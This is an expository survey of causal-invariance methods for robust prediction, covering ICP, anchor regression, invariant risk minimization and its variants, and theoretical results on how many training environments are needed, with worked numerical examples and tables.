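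For such cases, Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022), in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, propose taking the union of the minimally invariant sets instead of the intersection. A set is minimally invariant if it is invariant and contains no smaller invariant set. In the example, the union is {X₁, X₂}. Both variables are causes of Y, but the method does not identify which is direct.

A researcher who mainly wants predictions may prefer the largest useful invariant set. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) shows that this set consists of the direct causes of Y, the direct effects of Y that the interventions leave unaffected, and the direct causes of those effects. The set shrinks as the interventions affect more variables, and eventually only the direct causes of Y remain. If future interventions affect only the variables that past ones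 did, the larger set still predicts reliably. The paper calls the set's members "pragmatic direct causes", although some may be effects of Y.

### What breaks identification

All the designs above leave Y's equation unchanged. If one environment includes a direct intervention on Y, then under faithfulness no subset is invariant, and ICP returns an empty list no matter how many environments the researcher adds. The researcher can solve this by dropping the affected environment, provided they can tell which one it is.

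The way a researcher divides the data can cause the same trouble. Suppose a study of what leads pupils to get a degree divides them by their salary at age 40. A degree tends to raise salary, so among pupils with the same test scores and family background, those in the high-salary group are more likely to have one. The true causes then predict the outcome differently in the two groups, and the tests may reject them. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) requires that the variable defining the environments is neither an effect nor a direct cause of Y. One of its examples looks for causes of national fertility rates and uses continents as environments. Fertility does not determine a country's continent, but it is harder to check that the continent is not a direct cause of fertility. It acts as one if social norms differ between continents and affect fertility by a route that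 the measured variables miss.

Hidden confounders are harder to avoid. These are unmeasured variables that affect both Y and one of its causes. Let H be a hidden variable with variance 1, and let

X = Z + H and Y = X + H + ε,

where Z is a disturbance that differs between environments and ε has variance 1. Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit. A regression of Y on X gives a larger coefficient, because a high X is also a sign of a high H. The coefficient is 1.5 if Z has variance 1 and 1.25 if Z has variance 3. ICP therefore rejects {X}, which is the correct answer. It also rejects the empty set, because the variance of Y changes, and so it returns nothing.

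Confounding can also make ICP select the wrong variable. In another example from Peters and colleagues, X₂ is the only measured direct cause, but a hidden variable makes {X₂} fail the invariance test. The sets {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} both pass, so ICP returns X₁, which is only an indirect cause.

### Instrumental variables

Economists have long dealt with hidden confounders by using an instrumental variable, which influences X but has no direct effect on Y and no connection to H. The environment can serve as the instrument. Suppose Z is −1 in one environment and +1 in the other. The means of X and Y then each differ by 2 between the environments, and the ratio of these differences is 1, the true effect. H does not affect this ratio because its average is the same in both environments.

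The usual version of this method, two-stage least squares, first predicts X from the instrument and then regresses Y on the predicted values. According to Peters and colleagues, when the instrument takes only two values, this works only if Y does not influence X, the mean of X differs between the environments, and there is only one predictor. The method would fail in the earlier version of the example, where only the variance of Z changed.

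Peters and colleagues adapt ICP to handle that case. Instead of fitting a regression, they look for a coefficient b that gives Y − bX the same distribution in every environment. In the example,

Y − bX = (1 − b)Z + (2 − b)H + ε.

Z drops out only if b = 1, so the change in variance identifies the true effect. A second environment can provably identify the coefficients of any number of predictors in this way, if it adds independent disturbances that vary in every direction. But the coefficients are hard to compute, because ordinary regression no longer finds them and a direct search over possible values takes time that grows exponentially with the number of predictors.

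### Anchor regression

Instruments must not affect Y directly, and researchers often cannot be sure that they don't. In the example with Z at −1 and +1, suppose the environment also adds Z/2 directly to Y. Between the two environments, the mean of Y then differs by 3 and the mean of X by 2, so the instrumental estimate is 1.5 instead of 1, and the error cannot be detected from these data. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) confirms in general that the causal coefficient is not identifiable when the environment acts directly on Y or on the hidden variables.

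*Anchor regression* (2018) proposes a method that aims for robust predictions in such cases. An anchor is a variable that nothing else in the system influences, such as an environment label. It may affect the predictors, the hidden variables and Y itself. The method divides each prediction error into the part that the anchor predicts and the remainder. With environment labels, the first part is simply the average error in each environment. It then minimizes

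(mean squared remainder) + γ × (mean squared anchor part).

At γ = 1 this is ordinary regression. A larger γ puts more weight on making the average error similar in every environment. The paper proves that the solution minimizes the worst-case error over shifts of the kind seen in training, but up to √γ times as large.

The table applies this to the original example, in which Z is −1 or +1 in training and does not affect Y directly. It shows the mean squared error when Z takes larger values in new environments.

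| Method | Coefficient | Z = ±1 | Z = ±3 | Z = ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression (γ = 1) | 1.5 | 1.50 | 3.50 | 26.25 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 9) | 1.1 | 1.82 | 1.90 | 2.81 |
| True causal coefficient | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The causal coefficient has the same error however far Z moves, but that error is the largest of the three while Z stays within its training range. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) states more generally that causal models withstand arbitrarily strong disturbances of the predictors but often predict poorly when the disturbances are limited. Setting γ to 9 gives the best prediction if the researcher expects shifts up to three times as large as those in training.

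If the environment also adds Z/2 to Y, anchor regression with a very large γ gives a coefficient of about 1.5. This is wrong as an estimate of the causal effect, so setting X by hand would not raise Y by 1.5 per unit. But the coefficient predicts well as long as new environments act on X and Y in the same proportion as the old ones. Its mean squared error is then 1.25 for any Z, whereas the error of the true coefficient grows with the size of Z.

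### Experiments for a whole causal graph

ICP looks for the causes of one variable, while other researchers have asked how many experiments it takes to find every causal relation in a system. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) consider experiments that randomize chosen variables, which cuts those variables off from their usual causes. They assume that there are no hidden common causes, feedback or biased sampling, and that there is enough data to tell exactly which variables are independent.

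If each experiment randomizes at most one variable, N variables require N − 1 experiments in the worst case, so Y and ten predictors require ten. If an experiment can randomize any number of variables independently, the worst case is ⌊log₂N⌋ + 1 experiments, where the brackets mean rounding down. The same eleven variables then require four.

The smaller number comes from testing many pairs at once. An experiment that randomizes V₁ but not V₂ shows whether V₁ directly causes V₂. If it does not, V₂ may cause V₁ or there may be no direct link. A second experiment that randomizes only V₂, or neither variable, can settle which. Randomizing both gives no information about a direct link between them. One way to arrange the tests is to give each variable a different four-digit binary label and randomize it in the experiments where its label has a 1. A variable labeled 0110, for example, is randomized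 in the second and third experiments. Because any two labels differ in at least one digit, every pair has an experiment that randomizes only one of the two. The label 1111 must stay unused, because an experiment can't reveal what influences a variable it randomizes. Four experiments therefore cover up to 15 variables, and a sixteenth variable requires a fifth experiment.

More experiments are needed when practical limits restrict how many variables each one can randomize. With 16 variables and at most four randomized at a time, the formula of Eberhardt and colleagues gives seven experiments, compared with 15 when only one variable is randomized at a time.

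Finding only the direct causes of Y is much easier. A single experiment that independently randomizes all ten predictors and leaves Y alone is enough, because Y then depends on each of its direct causes and on no other predictor. The large experiment counts come from also having to learn the relations among the predictors, or from being unable to randomize so many variables at once.

### Two additional environments

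Recent results show that the whole graph can be identified from a fixed number of environments, however many variables it has. Montagna (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*, proves that two environments besides the original one are enough if the noise is Gaussian. The theorem allows nonlinear relations and makes the same assumptions about the system as the later theorem by Montagna and Locatello, including no loops and no hidden common causes. It doesn't require randomization or knowledge of which variables changed.

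However, the proof requires each environment to rescale the noise behind every variable, and no two variables may share the same pattern of rescaling. The proof does not apply if one environment doubles all the noise terms and the other triples them, but it could apply if the second environment instead rescaled each noise term by a different factor. Shifts in the mean of the noise do not contribute to the proof, because it relies on the shape of the distributions. ICP can learn from a shift in the mean, as the designs of Peters and colleagues show.

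Montagna and Locatello remove the Gaussian assumption. Their proof starts with a variable that has no effects. They measure how the slope of the log-density in that variable's direction changes from the original environment to each of the two new ones. Both changes contain the same unknown factor, which comes from the causal mechanism, so dividing one by the other removes it. The ratio depends only on the variable's own noise and is therefore independent of all the other variables. For a variable that does have effects, the ratio generally also reflects the noise in those effects. An algorithm can use this difference to find a variable without effects, remove it, and repeat until all the variables are in causal order.

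Both ICP and the two-environment theorems require Y's equation to stay fixed across environments. ICP also requires the noise in Y to keep the same distribution, whereas the theorems require the noise behind every variable to change, including the noise in Y. Environments that meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem would therefore make ICP reject the true causes, so a researcher has to know which kind of change the environments contain before choosing a method. Montagna and Locatello show that data can be used to detect whether some noise terms failed to shift, but they leave open what can still be identified in that case.

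Estimation can be hard even when few environments are needed. Montagna and Locatello tested their algorithm on simulated systems with 3,000 observations per environment. The estimated order contradicted about 10% of the causal links with three variables and about 30% with twenty, whereas a random order would contradict half on average. The established methods they compared it with did no better than chance, but those methods do not use multiple environments, and the test systems cannot be identified from a single environment. They present the algorithm mainly as a check on their theory and leave practical methods to future work.

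## Invariant risk minimization

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) and the designs built around it start from a list of measured variables, some of which cause the label. A photograph instead provides the values of several hundred thousand pixels, and no single pixel stands for the animal or the landscape. Text has a similar problem, because the meaning that matters for a label is usually spread over many words. Testing every subset of so many measurements is infeasible, but ICP would not work here even with unlimited computing power.

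*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) explains why a researcher sometimes has to compute new features from the measurements instead of choosing among them. Suppose that X₁ causes the label and X₂ is an effect of it, but the researcher can only measure mixtures of the two, such as O₁ = X₁ + X₂ and O₂ = X₁ − X₂. No subset of these measurements isolates X₁, because each one alone is a mixture and a regression on both can also use X₂. But the researcher can compute X₁ as half the sum of O₁ and O₂.

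Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) in 2019 to do this. A learned function Φ, called the representation, turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w predicts the label from the features. (They call w a classifier even when the label is a number.) The representation is invariant if a single classifier is optimal on top of it in every environment.

With squared error or cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification), the best unrestricted classifier depends only on the average label given the features. The definition then means that inputs with the same features have the same average label in every environment where they occur. ICP is stricter, requiring the whole distribution of the label given the predictors to stay the same. For yes-or-no labels the two requirements coincide, because the average determines the distribution. In *Against All Likelihood*,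 Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, restates the condition as Y ⊥ E | Φ(X), meaning that once the features are known, the environment E gives no further information about the label.

### A worked example

The numerical model from the first section, with the cause X₁, the label Y and the effect X₂, is Example 1 in the paper by Arjovsky and colleagues. The noise terms in X₁ and Y each have variance σ², which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, and the noise in X₂ has variance 1. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Regressing Y on both X₁ and X₂ gives coefficients of 1/11 and 10/11 in the first environment, and 1/21 and 20/21 in the second. A representation that keeps only X₁ is therefore invariant, while one that keeps both variables is not.

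Several other methods miss the invariant rule Ŷ = X₁. For any linear predictor aX₁ + bX₂, the mean squared error is

(1 − a − b)²σ² + (1 − b)²σ² + b².

Ordinary training (ERM) minimizes the average of this over the two environments, which gives a = 1/16 and b = 15/16. The resulting rule has training errors of about 0.92 and 0.96, compared with 10 and 20 for the invariant rule. But in a new environment with σ² = 0.1, its error is still about 0.88, while the invariant rule's falls to 0.1.

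Worst-case training, often called group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimizes the largest error over the environments. Every linear predictor has at least as large an error at σ² = 20 as at σ² = 10, so group DRO returns the best rule for σ² = 20, with coefficients 1/21 and 20/21. Some versions subtract a baseline from each environment's error so that a noisy environment does not dominate. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, this is still equivalent to minimizing some weighted average of the errors. In the example, minimizing any such average gives X₂ a coefficient between 10/11 and 20/21.

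Another approach is to look for features that have the same distribution in every environment. X₁ does not qualify, because its variance doubles. The only linear combination of X₁ and X₂ that qualifies is the one that multiplies both by zero.

ICP also requires the prediction errors to have the same distribution in every environment. The true rule's errors have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so ICP rejects {X₁}. It also rejects every other subset and returns nothing. Arjovsky and colleagues allow the noise in Y to change, since a noisier label does not alter the best prediction. They require only that the average of Y given its causes stays the same and that the variance of the noise stays within a finite range.

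### From the objective to IRMv1

Since a representation that ignores every input is also invariant, IRM looks for the invariant representation with the lowest training error:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower error than w.

Rₑ is the average error in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. The problem has two levels, because checking the constraint for one candidate Φ means finding the best classifier in each environment separately. Repeating that search throughout the training of a neural network is too slow, so Arjovsky and colleagues derive a practical version, IRMv1, in four steps.

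"Invariant Risk Minimization" first replaces the constraint with a penalty. The objective becomes the sum of Rₑ + λDₑ over the environments, where Dₑ measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and λ is the weight of the penalty, which the user has to choose. Invariance is no longer exact, because a predictor may violate the constraint if doing so lowers the error enough.

Next, they restrict w to linear classifiers and work out the penalty for squared error. The obvious choice for Dₑ, the squared distance between w and the best linear classifier in that environment, can move training away from the right answer. Suppose that Φ outputs X₁ and cX₂, and that w gives them weights of 1 and 0. The right answer is c = 0, where the squared distance is zero. But with c = 0.01 and σ² = 10, the best classifier gives cX₂ a weight of about 91 to undo the shrinking, so the squared distance is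 over 8,000. Because the distance falls as c grows from there, gradient descent moves c further from zero. Arjovsky and colleagues instead measure how badly w violates the equations that define the least-squares solution. In the example, this penalty is c²σ⁴, which is smooth and has its minimum at c = 0.

The restriction to linear classifiers makes the test weaker. If Φ is always zero, every linear classifier gives the same prediction, so all of them count as optimal even if the average label differs between environments. The error term normally rules out such a predictor, but Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether the method can still select other predictors that are not invariant.

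The third step fixes w. Otherwise, training could shrink Φ by a factor of ten and enlarge w by the same factor, which would leave the predictions unchanged but make the penalty 100 times smaller. Fixing w does not limit the possible predictions, because Φ can absorb any invertible change to w. The single number w = 1 is enough, and Φ then outputs the prediction itself. However, each environment then supplies only one equation, which requires that scaling the prediction up or down would not reduce the error, whereas a classifier over many features would supply one equation for each feature.

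In the example, one equation per environment is enough, because the only linear predictors that satisfy both equations are Ŷ = X₁ and Ŷ = 0, and the second has twice the error. In general, the solutions can form several separate pieces, one of which contains the zero predictor, so the outcome of training may depend on its starting point.

The last step extends the penalty to other losses. For squared error, it is proportional to the squared slope of the error as w moves away from 1. Classification losses such as cross-entropy have a slope too, so the same formula applies. IRMv1 is then:

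minimize over Φ: Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ(slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²]

If the loss is convex, a slope of zero at w = 1 means that w = 1 is optimal, but a small slope there does not show how far away the optimum is.

In the example, the ERM solution's error has a slope, with respect to the scale of its predictions, of about +0.59 at σ² = 10, where the predictions are slightly too large, and −0.59 at σ² = 20, where they are slightly too small. These slopes cancel in the pooled data. The penalty squares them before adding, so they no longer cancel, but it is small compared with the difference in error between the ERM solution and the invariant rule. The invariant rule therefore scores better only when the weight λ exceeds about 41. Even then, the best predictor for any finite λ uses a little of X₂, because the penalty is flat at the invariant rule while the error still falls as the predictor uses more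 of X₂.

### The first experiments

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on simulated data with ten causal and ten non-causal features. In some versions they scrambled the features, as in the mixtures O₁ and O₂, and in some they added hidden confounders. IRMv1 estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and ICP. ICP mostly avoided the non-causal features, but it also rejected most of the causal ones.

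Their second experiment, Colored MNIST, uses the handwritten digits of MNIST. The group labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped the label at random in 25% of cases. Someone who reads every digit correctly would therefore predict the label correctly 75% of the time. The group then coloured each digit red or green according to its label, but made the colour disagree with the label in 20% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. A rule based on colour alone is thus right in 85% of training cases on average, but in only 10% of test cases.

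| Predictor | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal invariant rule | 75% | 75% |

The ERM network did much worse than guessing in the test environment because it relied mainly on colour. The IRM network's training accuracy was about 17 points lower than the ERM network's, but its test accuracy was within about six points of that of the greyscale network, which had no access to colour. The IRM network was not perfectly invariant. For a given output, the share of images with label 1 still differed somewhat between environments, especially at extreme outputs, where there was little data.

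In 2019 this was a striking result, because nobody had told the network to ignore colour. But the task is very simple, and researchers have since analysed it by reducing each image to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. Lopez-Paz now concedes that the evidence that IRM outperforms ERM was limited. He attributes this to the difficulty of the optimization problem and to the label, which carries very little information about which features a model used. Language models produce longer answers, which may carry more. He suggests asking a language model the same question in several contexts and keeping what the answers have in common, but presents this as an untested sketch.

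### What each method holds constant

Methods related to IRM differ in what they keep the same across training environments. The last column of the table shows the linear rule each method would return in the worked example if it strictly enforced its requirement.

| Method | Held constant | Rule in the example |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | The best classifier given the features | Ŷ = X₁ |
| Risk extrapolation (REx) | The average error | Ŷ = X₂ |
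| Group DRO | Nothing (it minimizes the largest error) | Ŷ = (1/21)X₁ + (20/21)X₂ |
| Domain-invariant features | The distribution of the features | Ŷ = 0 |
| ICP | The coefficients and the distribution of the errors | None |

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) proposes two versions of REx. The simpler one, V-REx, penalizes the variance of the errors across environments. The other extends group DRO by allowing negative weights. Suppose a predictor has an error of 1 in one environment and 2 in another. Group DRO covers only mixtures of the two, so the worst case is 2. With weights of −1 and 2, the worst case becomes 3, which is the error to expect if the shift from the first environment to the second continued by the same amount. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes group DRO as a method for shifts among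 groups already observed, without a general guarantee for new ones.

REx works on Colored MNIST because the labels are equally noisy in every environment, so a rule based on the digit has the same error everywhere. In the worked example, the label is noisier in one environment than in the other. The only linear predictor with equal errors is then Ŷ = X₂, whose error is the noise in X₂, which has variance 1 in both environments. REx would therefore use the effect instead of the cause. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that REx cannot distinguish a poor fit from inherent noise, which gives IRM an advantage when some environments are harder than others.

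REx has the advantage over IRM when the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. The raw input is then already an invariant representation, so there is no reason to expect IRM to improve on ERM. Equalizing errors, as REx does, can still help, for example by making a small model fit rare inputs better.

Methods that match feature distributions can perform poorly when the proportion of each label changes between environments. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, half of the cases are positive in one environment and 90% in another. If the features have the same distribution in both, so do the predictions, and a classifier that predicts "positive" half the time can be correct in at most 60% of cases in the second environment. (Their paper gives this limit as 20%, which is too low.) A refined version matches the features separately for each label. It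 could solve Colored MNIST, where the proportions of digits and labels are the same in all environments, but it generally fails when the mix of inputs changes.

In practice, researchers replace these strict requirements with a penalty and choose its strength. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, studied how reliance on a spurious feature changes as the penalty gets stronger, first in a model solvable with formulas and then in small neural networks on constructed data. Matching the average features eliminated reliance on the spurious feature at a finite strength. V-REx reduced it gradually but never to zero, and group DRO reduced it at first but then levelled off. With IRM, reliance did not fall steadily and could drop suddenly at high strengths. The penalties also began to damage the stable features sooner with 256 samples per environment than with 8,192. A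 strength that works for one method or dataset is therefore a poor guide to the strength another needs.

### When the optimum holds in new environments

IRM aims for a low worst-case error over all environments, including unseen ones, but it lacks ICP's limit on the probability of selecting a false cause. According to Arjovsky and colleagues, a predictor that is invariant across all the environments they allow uses only the direct causes of the label and has the lowest possible worst-case error. Krueger and colleagues cite a related result by Koyama and Yamaguchi that, under fairly general assumptions, the invariant representation carrying the most information about the label gives the lowest worst-case error.

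Training, however, can enforce invariance only across the environments it includes. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this invariance extends to all environments if the representation and classifier are linear and the training environments are numerous and diverse enough. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives conditions under which the IRM optimum in the linear case recovers the best invariant predictor or, more often, fails to. It also shows that in the nonlinear case IRM can fail badly unless the test data resemble the training data.

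Lu and colleagues obtain a nonlinear guarantee by assuming more about how the data arise. In their model, hidden variables generate the input in the same way in every environment, and the distribution of these variables given the label and environment belongs to the broad exponential family. Under further technical conditions, their method recovers the hidden variables up to simple transformations, identifies which of them cause the label, and then trains a classifier on those. This avoids the two-level problem, but it depends on the assumed family being right for variables that nobody observes.

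Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, make no assumption of linearity. They suppose that the input has a part X₁ whose relation to the label never changes, while everything else may change arbitrarily. They prove that every solution of the two-level problem then also minimizes the worst-case error, for squared error or cross-entropy, under these conditions:

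- Every continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
- The training environments together cover every possible value of X₁.
- The representation has more dimensions than X₁.
- For squared error, the distribution of the label given X₁ has a continuous density. For cross-entropy, at least two labels are possible at every value of X₁.

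The first condition assumes much of what a user of IRM wants to establish. The robot's training rooms violate it, because a representation that detects only lamps is invariant there but not in a warehouse with lamps over the exits. Toyota and Fukumizu note that nobody has found which training environments would satisfy this condition in their general setting. The last condition rules out tasks in which X₁ determines the label. For example, an animal's shape may determine whether it is a cow.

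They also define invariance more strictly than Arjovsky and colleagues, requiring the whole distribution of the label given the features to stay the same. This definition excludes the worked example, where the noise in Y changes. The theorem applies only to exact solutions of the two-level problem, so it does not cover IRMv1, the version that Arjovsky and colleagues used in their experiments.

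## How many environments learned features require

A representation that is invariant in the training environments is useful only if it stays invariant in new ones. For linear representations, which multiply the input by a matrix, researchers have worked out how many training environments guarantee this. For nonlinear ones, such as neural networks, the main result is negative.

### Linear general position

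In the setting of Arjovsky and colleagues, the label is a weighted sum of hidden causal variables plus independent noise. The researcher has d measurements, which mix the causal variables with others that may be related to the noise in any way. The rank r of a linear representation is the number of independent features it keeps. According to their theorem, a representation of rank r that is invariant in the training environments is invariant in all environments, provided that there are more than

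d − r + d/r

training environments and that they lie in "linear general position". With ten measurements, the formula gives 19 for r = 1 and 7 for r = 5, so the researcher needs 20 environments in the first case and 8 in the second.

The formula comes from a counting argument. When a linear classifier is the best one for its features, its errors are uncorrelated with those features. In each environment, the covariances between the ten measurements and the errors form a vector of ten numbers, which the representation must map to zero. A representation of rank 5 maps a five-dimensional space to zero, and the vectors from the first five environments always fit into some space of that size. Each further environment imposes five conditions, because its vector must fit into the same space. Tuning the ten coefficients of a wrong predictor can meet these conditions for two more environments, but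 generally not for a third.

General position rules out environments that add nothing new. If the third environment is an even mixture of the first two, its vector is the average of theirs and lies in any subspace that contains both. General position also rules out environments that differ in only one respect. If they differ only in the variance of one noise term other than the label's, all their vectors lie in a single plane, however many environments there are, but a representation of rank 5 requires the vectors to span more than five dimensions.

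Arjovsky and colleagues prove that such failures have probability zero if the variances and covariances of the measurements in each environment are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Real environments are often more structured. In the robot's training rooms, every lamp moves with its dock, so the rooms violate general position no matter how many the engineers build.

The count is sufficient but often not necessary. In the earlier example with a cause X₁ and an effect X₂, the formula requires four environments, but two were enough. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic and note that two environments often sufficed in their experiments. The count is impractical for images. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 measurements, so the formula would require 853 environments for a linear representation of rank 10. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that nothing in the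 theorem connects the rank to the objective that invariant risk minimization (IRM) minimizes, so the theorem motivates the method but does not guarantee its solution.

### A threshold set by the spurious features

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, in a simple model, the number that matters is the number of spurious features, which they call environmental features. The model generates each example in three steps:

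1. The label y is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment.
2. The invariant features are Gaussian, with mean y·μ_c and a variance that never changes. The d_e environmental features are also Gaussian, but their mean y·μ_e and their variance depend on the environment.
3. A fixed function turns all the features into the observed input without losing information.

These results assume unlimited data from each environment. If the function in the third step is linear and there are more than d_e environments, then under mild conditions every linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint and has any predictive value ignores the environmental features. With d_e or fewer environments and linearly independent means, some representation that uses environmental features also satisfies the constraint, and it has a lower error than the best invariant predictor. Since IRM looks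 for the lowest error among the representations that satisfy its constraint, an exact solution in this case uses environmental features.

An example with two environmental features and two environments shows why. Each feature has variance 1 and is related to the label y in only one environment, the first in A and the second in B, where its mean is 2y. Neither feature is stable by itself, but their sum has mean 2y and variance 2 in both environments, so a representation that keeps the sum appears invariant.

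Suppose there is also one truly invariant feature with mean y and variance 1, and both labels are equally common. In a new environment C, both environmental features have mean −y, so their sum has mean −2y. The table shows how often each predictor, fitted to A and B, gives the right label.

| Features used | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 84% | 84% |
| Sum of the environmental features | 92% | 8% |
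| Both | 96% | 28% |

IRM selects the predictor in the last row. Even the sum alone performs better in training than the invariant feature, and Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this can happen in general. In their calculations for small examples, predictors that used only environmental features continued to perform better until the number of environments reached roughly d_e − d_c, where d_c is the number of invariant features.

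A stricter notion of invariance would not help here, because the sum has exactly the same distribution given the label in A and B. Risk extrapolation, which equalizes errors across environments, would accept it too. If the variances differ between environments, some weighted sum still passes, but with different weights. The best classifier for a Gaussian feature depends on the ratio of its mean to its variance, so a weighted sum passes if this ratio is the same in both environments.

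A third environment closes the loophole only if it is different enough. If both environmental features had mean y there, it would not help, because their sum would again have mean 2y. If both have mean 2y, the sum has mean 4y, and no other combination of the two features is stable across all three environments. The means in A and B are two points in a plane, and a line passes through any two points. The stable combination measures position at right angles to that line. Likewise, with three environmental features, a plane passes through any three points, so the number of environments needed rises with the number of environmental features.

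Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold in a simulation with three invariant and six environmental features. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the environmental ones allowed 99.8% as long as their relation to the label did not change. With fewer than six environments, IRM performed about as well as ordinary training (ERM) and failed as badly when the researchers reversed that relation. With exactly six, IRM occasionally succeeded. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect this is because the misleading solution is then a single point, which the optimizer may fail to find. With seven or more, IRM behaved much like the best invariant predictor.

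The threshold also fits the success of IRM on Colored MNIST, which has two training environments and one spurious feature, colour. The match is only suggestive, because the data are not Gaussian and the network is not linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect realistic high-dimensional data to have far more environmental features than environments.

### Nonlinear representations

Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to extend their theorem to nonlinear representations, with each environment again removing one degree of freedom until only the invariant solution remained. They could not find a suitable version of the general position assumption, and Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that the intuition behind the extension is wrong.

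The argument places a ball around each cluster of environmental features seen in training, with one cluster for each label in each environment. Inside the balls, the representation outputs only the invariant features. Outside them, it outputs both invariant and environmental features, and the classifier on top is the one that ERM would choose.

In high dimensions, this predictor is almost impossible to tell from an invariant one during training. With 100 environmental features of variance 1, most examples lie about 10 units from the centre of their cluster. If the balls have a radius of about 14, at most four training examples in a million fall outside them. The penalty in IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, shrinks with the square of the fraction of examples outside the balls.

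In a new environment whose clusters lie far from all the balls, nearly every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the relation between the environmental features and the label is also reversed strongly enough there, the predictor is wrong about 97% of the time. A robot with this flaw would look for docks in rooms that resemble its training rooms and for lamps everywhere else, so no test in a familiar room would reveal the flaw.

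This result does not contradict the optimality theorem of Toyota and Fukumizu, which covers only exact solutions, because the predictor is not exactly invariant: a few training examples fall outside the balls. But IRMv1 weighs invariance against error, and the flawed predictor has the lower error on those few examples. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the objective will often favour it. They prove that such a predictor exists, but not that training a neural network would find it. Training environments that cover the whole range of the environmental features would prevent the problem, but Rosenfeld and colleagues would expect ERM to work about as well in that case.

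### Removing the unstable directions

Some methods need fewer environments because they use more of the structure of the data. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) keeps the linear Gaussian model but drops the IRM objective. Its methods, abbreviated ISR, find the input directions that belong to environmental features, remove them, and train an ordinary classifier on the rest. For 100 environmental features, IRM needs 101 environments, and the table gives the number the ISR methods need.

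| Method | What it compares between environments | Environments needed |
|---|---|---|
| ISR-Mean | Average input for one label | 101 |
| ISR-Multiclass, with ten classes | Average input for each class | 11 |
| ISR-Cov | Covariance of the inputs for one label | 2 |

ISR-Mean averages the inputs with label +1 in each environment. The invariant features contribute equally to every average, so any difference between two averages lies in an environmental direction. In the example above, the averages of the three features are (1, 2, 0) in A and (1, 0, 2) in B. Their difference, (0, 2, −2), shows that the first environmental feature minus the second is unstable, but gives no information about the sum of the two. ISR-Mean therefore has the same limitation as IRM and needs as many environments. It is easier to compute, however, because it uses only averages, a standard matrix decomposition and an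 ordinary classifier instead of solving IRM's difficult optimization problem.

Each class supplies its own differences between environments, so 10 classes and 11 environments give 100 differences, enough to cover 100 directions if none are redundant. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, a second class does not help, because the mean for one label is the negative of the mean for the other.

ISR-Cov needs only two environments, however many environmental features there are. In the model, all environmental features share one variance within each environment. If that variance differs between two environments, their covariance matrices differ in exactly the environmental directions. The method could not identify these directions from environments A and B, which both have variance 1. It could also miss an environmental feature whose variance stayed fixed while others changed, but the model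 rules this case out.

Wang and colleagues stress that their methods require fewer conditions than the theorem about IRM. ISR-Mean places no condition on the variances, and ISR-Cov places none on the means. That comparison holds within the Gaussian model. Outside it, both methods need the invariant features to have the same distribution given the label in every environment, a condition that IRM does not require. In the example with X₁ and X₂, only the effect X₂ meets this condition, so a method that compared covariances given the label would keep the effect and discard the cause.

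For real data, Wang and colleagues apply their methods to features from the hidden layers of a trained neural network. They report that this consistently raised accuracy on the worst-performing groups in several image, text and tabular datasets, including for networks already trained with IRM. Their theorems do not cover this use, because these features may not follow the linear model.

### Hidden factors from a few interventions

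Causal representation learning has the more ambitious aim of recovering all the hidden causal variables behind a set of measurements and the graph that links them. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove that the number of environments needed can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of hidden variables. They assume that the hidden variables influence one another linearly and that the measurements are a fixed linear mixture of them, without measurement error.

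In each environment, an intervention holds several factors constant, and the researcher does not need to know which. The constant factors contribute no variation, so the measurements vary in fewer directions, each belonging to one or more of the factors that still vary. To isolate one factor's direction, the researcher finds the direction shared by all the environments in which that factor varies. This works if, for any two factors, one environment holds the first constant but not the second, and another does the reverse.

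Five such environments are enough for ten factors, because there are ten ways to choose two environments out of five and each factor can be frozen in a different pair. With larger sets instead of pairs, 13 environments are enough for 1,000 factors. If each intervention froze only one factor, the number of environments would have to grow in proportion to the number of factors.

Recovering the graph also requires data without interventions at two noise levels, and each factor's noise must be rescaled by a different ratio. Montagna's theorem for measured variables has a similar condition. If the label is one of the factors, the recovered graph shows its direct causes.

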